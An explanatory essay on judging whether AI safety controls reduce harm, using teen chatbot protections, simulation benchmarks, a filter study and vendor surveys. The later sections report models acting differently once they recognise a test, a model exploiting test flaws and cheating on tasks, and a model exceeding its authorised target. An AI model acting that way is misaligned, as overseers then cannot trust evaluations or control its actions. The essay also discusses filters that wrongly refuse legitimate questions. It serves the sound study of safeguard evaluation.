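# What counts as credible evidence that an AI safety control reduces harm

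## What it means for a safety control to reduce harm

A safety control, or safeguard, is a technical or organizational measure for preventing or limiting harm from an AI system. Examples include an output filter that blocks dangerous answers, an age check, a limit on who may use a model, and a rule that a person must review a system's decisions before they take effect. Companies adopt safeguards, insurers ask about them, and governments write them into law, often without knowing whether they prevent any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of research on general-purpose AI, lists "the limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" in varied real-world use as a key challenge for policymakers. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attributed part of the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics for safeguards'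 real-world performance.

One common claim is that a safety control makes a chatbot safer for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, promised "stronger built-in safety protections" for users aged 13 to 17. The product is a bundle of settings, instructions, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories), not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies. OpenAI rejected the testing as unrepresentative.

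### From a control on paper to fewer people hurt

A control reduces harm only if it meets five conditions. It has to be documented. Someone has to switch it on and configure it for the people it is meant for. It has to work when tested, and it has to change what happens in ordinary use. Finally, that change has to result in fewer people being harmed. A control can meet any of the first four conditions and still fail the next.

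Under OpenAI's written rules for users under 18, the model should not suggest it has personal feelings for them. The rules are good evidence that OpenAI has a policy, but the institute's testers found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person.

A control also has to be active for the users it is meant to protect. The institute registered test accounts with adult ages and used them over many days. None moved into the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its age prediction is designed to wait for several signals, can take up to two weeks, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. That design may be sensible, but a 13-year-old whose account never switches gets no benefit from the teen version, however well it performs.

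The parental alerts produced a sharper dispute. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that most of this testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were active, since linking two accounts can take hours. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports Common Sense Media's reply that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered one. The missing alerts could mean that the control was not yet on, as OpenAI suggests, or that it was on and did not work, as Common Sense Media's reply implies. These faults need different repairs,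 and the public statements don't establish how much each contributed.

A simpler control has much better evidence for the next step, performance in a test. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. About half included a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the conversation. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and point to outside help. One language model played the teenager, following scenarios written by clinicians, and another scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it, and all 18 chatbots improved. Since the scenarios, the simulated teenager and the other settings stayed the same, the prompt is the obvious explanation.

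No actual teenagers took part, however, and the average combines very different results. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. If the most serious harm comes mostly through missed suicide risk, a prompt like this could remove two-fifths of all failures yet prevent very few deaths. To find out, someone would have to observe what happens to teenagers after the conversation ends, and neither the institute's test results nor OpenAI's published usage figures include that information.

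### The effect and its size

The effect of a control is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened to the same people or organizations without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, because the same teenager cannot both have and lack a filter during the same week. Researchers have to estimate it from outcomes for other people or at another time.

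Even a figure from real use is weak evidence unless it comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the control. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The reminders target teenagers who have already spent a long time in ChatGPT, and many long conversations are about to end anyway. Suppose the true figure was 48 in 100. If 45 of those conversations would have stopped without a reminder, the reminder accounts for three; if ten would have stopped, it accounts for 38. The published figure is consistent with both cases, which OpenAI could tell apart by withholding the reminder from a random share of eligible conversations.

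The Youth AI Safety Institute did have a comparison. It ran its full set of tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The earlier run stands in for the counterfactual. This is a strength, though the difference between the two runs would also include the effects of any other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in those weeks.

Once there is an estimate of the counterfactual, there are two usual ways to express the effect. Write R₀ for the risk of harm without the control and R₁ for the risk with it, over the same period:

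Absolute risk reduction = R₀ − R₁

Relative risk reduction = (R₀ − R₁) / R₀

If 4 in 10,000 teenage users a year suffer some serious harm without a filter, and 3 in 10,000 with it, the relative reduction is 25%. The absolute reduction is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 teenagers must use the filter for a year to prevent one case. Among five million users that makes 500 fewer cases a year, which may well be worth having. A company will naturally advertise the 25%, but anyone weighing the filter against its drawbacks needs the absolute reduction, which depends on how common the harm was without the filter.

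Cybersecurity provides an example with a far higher starting risk. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, cites a survey in which 80% of firms without a set of six basic controls had suffered attacks, compared with 42% of firms with them. That is an absolute difference of 38 percentage points and a relative difference of 47.5%. The difference alone does not establish how much the controls reduced attacks, because the firms chose whether to adopt them and reported their own incidents.

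### Ideal conditions, ordinary use and stand-ins for harm

Medicine distinguishes efficacy, the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in ordinary use. The gap can be wide for security controls. One review describes a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures. The researchers invented four firms and their networks, then drew 200 real software vulnerabilities at random, of which 137 could have affected the firms. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137.

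That number assumes that firms install security updates promptly, which they often fail to do. It also assumes that attackers pick vulnerabilities at random, but they look for the ones that give the most access for the least effort, and they only ever exploit about 5% of the total. The review contrasts controls with vaccines, whose doses are nearly identical and which nurses and doctors give the same way each time. Two firms that both report having a control may have set it up so differently that they hardly have the same control. The review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

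With chatbots, a good part of the gap comes from the users. Mock and colleagues simulated some teenagers who accepted a refusal and others who pushed back. Pushing back raised the failure rate on requests for help with substance misuse by 11.9 percentage points without the added prompt and by 4.0 points with it. A test's overall result therefore depends on the proportion of insistent users its designers include, and nobody knows what proportion of real teenagers would push back.

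Serious harm is also rare, which makes it hard to study directly. At the rates in the invented example, investigators who followed 1,000 teenagers with the filter and 1,000 without would expect less than one case in each group. So investigators usually measure a proxy outcome in place of harm, such as the number of blocked outputs or the share of test attacks that succeed.

A proxy measure is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm. In response to criticism of its crisis referrals, OpenAI pointed to an increase in the hotline information that ChatGPT displayed to users under 18. The chatbot could have been recognizing more crises, but it could equally be that more teenagers were in crisis, that ChatGPT had identified more of its users as teenagers, or that it was showing the hotline to people who did not need it. The institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four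 warranted referrals is more informative because it gives the misses as a share of all warranted referrals, although the testers decided which conversations warranted one. Neither figure measures whether teenagers who saw the hotline number called it.

A failure rate also depends on how a study counts failures. *SAFE-Teen* counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so 43.3% is not the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. In the matched conversations where the teenager accepted outside help, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9%.

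People arguing over a control first need to agree on its purpose. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor instead of handing over answers, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix. Common Sense Media counted this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it had built the exit on purpose. Study Hours clearly can't stop a teenager who is determined to leave, but they might still nudge teenagers toward using ChatGPT as a tutor. Testing whether a determined teenager can get out doesn't measure that effect.

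### Why a comparison can mislead

Most comparisons of people or firms with and without a control are open to confounding, meaning that something associated with the control, rather than the control itself, may cause the difference in outcomes. Organizational maturity (the general quality of a firm's staff, budget and risk management) is a common confounder, because well-run firms both adopt more controls and have fewer incidents for other reasons. Confounding can also hide a real benefit. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* gives the example of financial firms, which invest in the best controls but still suffer many attacks because attackers target them.

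A selection effect arises when the cases in a study differ systematically from those outside it. Teenagers who give ChatGPT their true age probably differ from those who register as adults, so results for the first group may not hold for the second. Selection also affects which controls researchers study. They can scan a company's internet-facing machines from outside, so they know much more about those machines than about internal controls.

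Reporting bias means that some incidents or results are more likely than others to be noticed, recorded or published. A vendor has little reason to publish a study in which its own product failed, so published results can make controls look more effective than they are. Incident counts have the opposite bias when a control improves detection. For example, working parental alerts would reveal more dangerous conversations, so the alerts would seem to have made matters worse.

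Displacement occurs when a control blocks harm in one place and the harm moves to another product, site or method. If a filter stops 100 users from getting a harmful answer and 60 of them get it from a rival chatbot, the company's records will show 100 harmful answers prevented, but only 40 were. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of AI in scholarly publishing, found that defensive measures there rarely removed a risk without changing where it appeared.

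### What a control costs

A full account of a control's benefit subtracts the harm and expense the control causes. Filters block legitimate questions, such as one about drugs from a teenager doing a school assignment, or one about self-harm from someone worried about a friend. People also have to check what the system flags. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* warns that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while ordinary users still face its false alarms and compliance costs. Age prediction also reduces privacy, because it uses data on when users are active and what they talk about.

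Harm from false reassurance is harder to count. The Youth AI Safety Institute worried that the teen version would give parents "false confidence" in protections that often fail. A parent who relies on alerts may ask fewer questions at home. If the alerts then do not arrive, the child can be less safe than without the control (R₁ > R₀).

### The kinds of evidence

In medicine, policymakers often give priority to randomized trials. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the science of AI is too immature for such a narrow standard and that policy should also draw on simulation, adversarial testing and historical cases. Using these other kinds of evidence is reasonable where no trials exist, but it makes keeping track of what was observed in each more important.

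| Kind of evidence | What the investigator observes | What stays out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory tests | A system's responses to prompts or attacks that testers choose | Real users, and whatever happens after the response |
| Expert judgement and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | What informed people expect a control to do, and why | Whether they are right |
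| Vendor surveys | What respondents say about their controls and incidents | Incidents they missed or kept quiet about |
| Incident reports | Harms that somebody noticed and recorded | Unnoticed harms, and usually the number of people exposed |
| Insurance claims | Losses for which policyholders sought payment | Uninsured losses, and harms with no price |
| Natural experiments | Outcomes for cases that an outside event, such as a new law, did and did not affect | Other changes that came at the same time |
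| Randomized deployments | Outcomes for users or organizations that received the control by chance, and for those that did not | Very rare or slow harms, and often displacement outside the trial |

Random assignment gives the best estimate of the counterfactual, but researchers still have to choose an outcome that measures harm. If OpenAI withheld break reminders from teenagers at random and measured how soon their conversations ended, it would learn whether the reminders shorten conversations, but not whether the teenagers were better off.

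## Laboratory tests, safety cases and expert judgement

Most of what AI developers publish about their safeguards comes from tests in which nobody could have been harmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, is typical. It covers the model's replies to difficult prompts and to users under 18, its resistance to attempts to get around its restrictions, and its handling of simulated mental-health conversations. Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, ran some of the tests. Such tests can show that a control is useless before anyone relies on it. Using the results to estimate how much harm a control prevents requires further assumptions, some of which researchers have begun to check.

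### How a safeguard test works

A basic test uses one set of requests that the system should refuse or handle with special care, and another set of harmless requests. The harmless ones should preferably look similar to the first set, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. Testers put both sets to the system with the safeguard off and again with it on, and a person or another model grades the replies.

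Suppose a safeguard is tested on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Turning it on reduces failures on the harmful set from 400 to 100, a 75% drop, but raises wrongful refusals on the harmless set from 10 to 60. Testers who left out the harmless set would miss the extra refusals and would give a perfect score to a system that refused everything.

The two sets are equal in size, which is convenient for testing but very unlike ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 2 in 100,000 conversations. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of everything else would be correct in about 99% of its blocks on a test with equal sets. In 100,000 real conversations, it would block about two that broke the rules and 1,000 that did not. Because nearly all requests in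 ordinary use are harmless, a test needs to measure wrongful refusals very precisely.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* is a far more elaborate test. In this simulation, adding a prompt about the user's age cut chatbots' failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Twelve clinicians helped to design the test and wrote its 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's opening message, facts that the teenager might reveal later, and a description of a safe response. A second clinician reviewed each scenario.

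Mock and colleagues then turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions by varying the teenager's behavior. For example, when a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the software copied the conversation up to that point and had the simulated teenager agree in one copy and decline in the other. Because the copies were identical until then, the teenager's answer is the likely cause of any consistent difference afterwards. The method only works on chatbots that offer help, so a chatbot that never suggests telling a parent is left out of that comparison.

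The researchers based the prompt on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. Pooling the results for the 18 chatbots by area of risk gives these failure rates:

| Area of risk | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship with the chatbot (emotional dependence, romantic or sexual talk) | 51.8% | 14.3% | 72% |
| Medical and therapeutic boundaries (diagnosis, medication advice) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 32% |
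| Acute harm (suicide, self-harm, abuse, eating disorders and similar dangers) | 37.1% | 24.5% | 34% |

The prompt helped most where it gave a plain prohibition, such as the one on romantic roleplay. It helped much less with skills like noticing an indirect sign of suicide risk. Some of the gains were also partial. On emotional dependence, many bad replies became mediocre ones, raising the share that only partly met the standard from 42% to 67%.

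The average also conceals large differences between chatbots. With the prompt, failures on acute harm fell from 26.5% to 10.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only from 51.8% to 48.5% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that added the prompt to the Gemini model because of the overall result would get almost none of the benefit it expected where failure is most dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had an overall failure rate of 14.0% without the prompt, well below the average for chatbots with it, so some companies might reduce failures more by changing the model than by adding the prompt.

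The grading is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the conversations, and it agreed with the majority of three clinicians on 91% of the judgements where there was a majority. Most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 where Sonnet and the clinicians both rated a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A grader that is too strict would inflate the failure rate in both conditions, which would cast more doubt on the rates themselves (43.3% and 24.9%) than on the conclusion that the prompt helped.

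*SAFE-Teen* also doesn't measure whether the prompt made chatbots overcautious, because none of its 22 criteria penalizes a chatbot for refusing to answer a harmless question.

### What simulated teenagers can show

Simulation lets researchers test 18 chatbots on the same crisis hundreds of times, which would be unethical with real teenagers. It works well for finding out whether a chatbot will give a diagnosis if asked repeatedly, or whether a prompt changes its responses.

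It is a poor way to learn how often those situations arise, because the designers chose the scenarios and the clinicians drew on cases from their own practice, while many teenagers who use chatbots never see a clinician. Four clinicians compared two models for playing the teenager across ten conversations. They rated the winning model "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No adolescents checked the messages. The conversations stopped after 20 exchanges, though emotional dependence may take months to develop.

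Test results also depend on the instructions given to the simulated user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. They instructed the model playing the user to look for a safety failure, and the conversation ended once that model flagged one. A high risk score therefore indicates that a determined search can elicit concerning replies, but it doesn't show how often a depressed person would receive them. When the researchers used an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic models to play the user and grade the replies, the mean score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale of concerning behavior, though it was still the lowest of the nine. Comparisons between chatbots under the same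 simulation seem more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

### A filter in real conversations

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 British adults for 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, with a safeguard checking the chatbot's replies. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. The safeguard was a small language model that the researchers had trained to classify each reply before the participant saw it. If it classified a reply as harmful, the system discarded that reply and generated another.

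The classifier was trained on about 6,300 pieces of advice that professionals such as doctors and career coaches had rated from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). In testing, it distinguished levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4 with 96% accuracy, but this test left out borderline advice at level 2. When the classifier had to choose the exact level, its accuracy was 70%. The professionals' ratings showed only slight to fair agreement, and the researchers removed the examples with the most disagreement. Real conversations include borderline advice, so 96% probably overstates the classifier's accuracy in live use.

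After the study, the researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and concluded that 0.09% of all replies had potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one such reply. These figures are useful for estimating how often an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o went wrong in mid-2025. They are much weaker evidence that the filter reduces harm, because it was on for everyone. The study randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation.

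The trial compared two sets of instructions to the chatbot, one that emphasized safety and one that did so only minimally, and found no detectable difference in harmful advice. Pareto's *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, a case study by the company that recruited the professionals, presents this as proof that safety instructions don't work. *SAFE-Teen* suggests that they do. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mock and colleagues tested difficult scenarios in which chatbots failed constantly, so an improvement was easy to see, while the British study left little to improve. Suppose half the participants had received each set of instructions, and the safety instructions halved the number of people affected. The 22 cases would then be expected to split about 15 to 7. Two equally good sets of instructions would produce a split at least that uneven 13% of the time, so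 a study this size could easily fail to detect an effective instruction.

### Why blocked answers are not averted harms

Pareto's case study also has a heading about "Protecting 2,302 People" and states that no harmful messages got through. The second claim would require a classifier that never misses harmful advice. The researchers reviewed the replies it flagged, so they know something about its false alarms, but they did not check the unflagged replies for harmful advice.

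Even the 22 intercepted cases are not 22 harms. The number of harms averted is roughly the product of:

- the number of people who had a reply blocked
- the share whose blocked reply was really harmful
- the share of those who would have acted on it
- the share of those whom acting on it would have hurt
- the share who did not get the same advice somewhere else

About 76% of participants who discussed a personal problem later reported following the chatbot's advice. If the same proportion would have followed harmful advice, one in ten of those would have suffered for it, and nobody found the advice elsewhere, the filter averted harm to between one and two people. The one-in-ten rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one. The amount of harm averted depends at least as much on these other factors as on the number of blocks.

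Block counts depend heavily on what the detector is designed to flag. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of warnings to chatbot users about possible problems in their conversations, the detector flagged 335 of 520 conversations (64%) in a week when participants saw no warnings. The classifier in the British study would have affected about 1% of conversations. The rate was higher in *Safety Nudges* because its detector covered a wider range of problems, not because its users were in more than 60 times as much danger.

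The following week, when participants could see the warnings, the detector flagged 391 of 591 conversations (66%). The warnings may still have had an effect, because they are meant to change what people do with an answer, and participants may well have double-checked doubtful claims without changing the number of flags. Participants found most of the warnings they rated to be useful, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that the warnings prevented a bad decision.

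A rise in the number of answers a filter blocks is as hard to interpret as the rise in ChatGPT's hotline messages. A company could learn more by having human reviewers check random samples of both the answers its filter blocks and those it lets through, but it still wouldn't know what happened to the people involved.

### Why results may not carry over

#### Attackers choose where to attack

A failure rate is an average over requests that the testers chose. People who misuse an AI system choose their own requests and will favor whatever works, just as hackers concentrate on a few software vulnerabilities. They can also try repeatedly. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Stopping 99% is excellent for insults or bad medical advice, but for information that is dangerous as soon as one person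 has it, the more relevant measure is how much time and skill a determined person needs to get it.

Companies therefore hire people to attack their systems before release, a practice called red teaming. Their attacks are closer to real misuse than a fixed list of prompts, which developers can end up training their models to pass. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that human testers may settle on stereotyped strategies that don't resemble real conversations. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but whether it finds one depends on its methods and effort as well as on the safeguard.

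#### Users may have a different version

An AI model reaches people through many products, with varying safeguards. During the 2024 US campaign, the news organization Proof News tested models' election answers through the interfaces that developers use to build on them. Its *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to better reflect their work on election accuracy, while Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first.

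That is a fair objection to using the results as a measure of the consumer chatbots, but the results are still relevant because other companies use the same developer interfaces to build apps that many people use. The objection also applies to good results, so a chatbot doing well in a test on its company's own website is weak evidence about a third-party app that runs the same model. *SAFE-Teen* has this limitation because it used developer interfaces and a prompt that approximates the ones companies keep private.

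The same product may respond differently to different people. Hsu reported early work on this by political scientists and computer scientists in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, but the researchers considered it too soon for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. If their early observations hold up, results from one tester's account will not be enough to show how a product responds to other users.

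#### Models may recognize the test

An AI model may behave differently if it identifies a conversation as a test, so it could pass a safety test and then misbehave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

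Some preliminary evidence supports that fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

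A larger comparison found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

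So a test can be too lenient or too harsh when the model recognizes it, and there is no standard correction. Counting how often models recognize tests also doesn't show how much their behavior changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, but that it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Developers can estimate the change by running the same task with and without cues that it is a test, as peralice did, or by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The comparison with real use is more convincing, but only a company with access to its users' traffic can make it.

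### When a test finds no failures

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

How much a zero proves depends on the number of trials. Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

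(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after zero failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%. Either rate would be a large improvement on 48%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

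In the British advice study, too, none of the 2,302 participants reported exposure to harmful or distressing content. That puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.13%, or about one person in 770. In a service with five million similar users, about 6,500 people could still be exposed. The lack of reports also provides little evidence about the filter. If only one in ten people who received harmful advice would have reported it, there was about a 10% chance of no reports even if all 22 intercepted cases had reached participants.

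The rule assumes that observers detect every failure. If they detect only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. Similar trials also provide less information than the same number of independent trials. A thousand trials consisting of ten slight variations on each of 100 scenarios may provide little more information than 100 trials.

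The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials, which is its most serious limit. It does not cover a newer model, a new group of users, or an attacker who has learned from earlier attempts, and more trials under the old conditions would not extend it to them. After adding to its account of the GPT-6 Astra tests, OpenAI acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

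### Harms that have never happened

There are no past cases of the worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, so the historical record is nearly useless for estimating their risk. Four years without such a catastrophe would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 53% a year, even if the technology had not changed in that time. Companies and governments therefore combine indirect evidence with judgement.

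#### Tests of dangerous abilities

One approach is to test whether a model could help cause the harm. Developers can't ask it to make a pathogen, so they use harmless stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses would hold up in 21 unpublished biology experiments. In another, it carried out a simulated laboratory procedure on harmless organisms. These tests help estimate how much danger there would be without a safeguard, but they don't measure how much of that danger the safeguard removes.

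Test results are also open to interpretation. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the problems as intended. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the page so readers can allow for it, but an approval requirement still creates a risk of reporting bias.

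#### Trials with novices

A more direct method is to give people without expertise a task and see whether AI helps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop weapons.

In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful one. To evaluate a safeguard, the trial needs a third group that uses the model with the safeguard on. Suppose 10% succeed with the internet alone, 25% with the unrestricted model and 12% with the safeguarded one. The unrestricted model then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the safeguard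 removes 13 of those points.

These trials provide evidence about people that prompts and simulations can't supply. But volunteers on a short trial may lack the persistence of someone with a serious plan, and success on one step doesn't show that a person could build a working weapon. Small trials can also be falsely reassuring. With 50 people in each group, a true increase in the success rate from 10% to 20% could easily be indistinguishable from chance. A more capable model can also make any result obsolete.

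#### Safety cases

Engineers have long written safety cases, arguments that a system is safe enough to use, for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. A safety case begins with a broad claim and breaks it down into narrower claims that evidence can support. For an AI model, the broad claim might be that it will not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The narrower claims might be that the model refuses nearly all requests for such help, that a separate filter catches most of what the model lets through, that the company closes misusers' accounts before they learn enough to matter, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

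Setting out the argument this way lets a reader see that even an excellent filter doesn't support the claim about theft, or that the evidence for account closures comes from a different product. It also shows how doubts add up. If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 81%. Where two safeguards back each other up, the conclusion is more likely to hold, provided that the same trick or fault doesn't defeat both.

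But a safety case can't be better than its evidence, and the people who write one usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the hazard. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. The obvious remedy is an independent reviewer with the time and authority to look for missing hazards. For AI, that reviewer also needs access to the model and freedom to publish.

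#### Expert surveys

When even a safety case would rest on guesses, researchers can survey experts instead. In a typical survey, specialists rate measures such as outside audits or limits on access by how much each would reduce a risk and how practical it would be. The results are a reasonable guide to which measures to test first, and a government that wants to act as a precaution may have no better evidence. But surveys record experts' beliefs, which are often based on the same few laboratory studies, so agreement among 50 experts is much weaker evidence than 50 independent findings would be.

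Experts may not agree even when they can see what they are judging. Agreement among the professionals who rated advice for the British classifier ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 by subject, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two clinicians rated how concerning the same chatbot replies were, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.41. Specialists who rate a safeguard's effect on a catastrophe that has never occurred have far less to go on than these raters, who had the text in front of them. A survey that publishes only the specialists' average rating hides how much they disagree.

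The wording of the question also matters. If most respondents call a measure "highly effective", readers can't tell whether they expect it to remove 30% of the risk or 90%. Asking each expert for the probability of the harm over a set period, with and without the measure, produces an estimate of absolute risk reduction. The numbers will be rough, but others can then challenge the reasoning behind them and revise them when better evidence arrives.

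## Vendor surveys

Firms that sell security products or advice run many surveys asking organizations how well their controls have worked. These surveys have an advantage over laboratory tests because they cover real organizations instead of simulated users. But respondents may not know what a control prevented, and the firm that publishes their answers often sells that control.

IBM's annual study of data breaches is one of the best-known vendor surveys. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. IBM pays for the study, analyzes the results and publishes them.

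### A study made up of victims

For the 2026 edition, Ponemon conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 organizations in 16 countries and regions, or about six per organization. All 602 had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the researchers chose the organizations by judgement, not at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The researchers believed their selection favored organizations with mature security programs. They did not test whether organizations that declined to take part differed from those that did.

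The costs in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* are estimates, not figures from company accounts. According to its methodology, interviewees gave a value on a number line for each type of cost and a separate estimate for indirect costs. The Ponemon Institute, which conducted the research, left out very small and very large breaches. It also recruits different organizations each year, so a change between editions may only reflect who took part.

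This design may give a rough idea of what a medium-sized breach costs, but it is poorly suited to measuring what a control prevents. IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings, because they favor the kinds of identity, encryption and security automation products it sells. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article about the results, ends with links to the company's data security products. A sponsor can shape a survey's message by choosing which controls to ask about and which differences to put in the headline, though none of this suggests that anyone made up data.

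### Why the 92% figure proves little

According to the 2026 study, 92% of organizations that had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. Such controls include limits based on a person's role and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The 2025 figure was 97%, which IBM (2025) announced with the claim that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". Cybersecurity Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported the 2026 figure as a failure by the victims to control access properly.

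Neither percentage supports IBM's claim, because both describe only victims. If 92% of all organizations lacked proper controls, about 92% of victims would lack them even if the controls did nothing. If only half of all organizations lacked them, the 92% figure would mean that victims were much more likely than other organizations to lack them.

IBM did publish figures that seem to allow a comparison. In the 2026 study, 21% of the organizations had an AI-related breach, and 40% of the whole sample applied access controls to AI models and data. Treating "access controls" and "proper access controls" as the same thing gives these approximate numbers:

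| | AI-related breach | Other breach only | Total | Share with an AI-related breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| Without access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |
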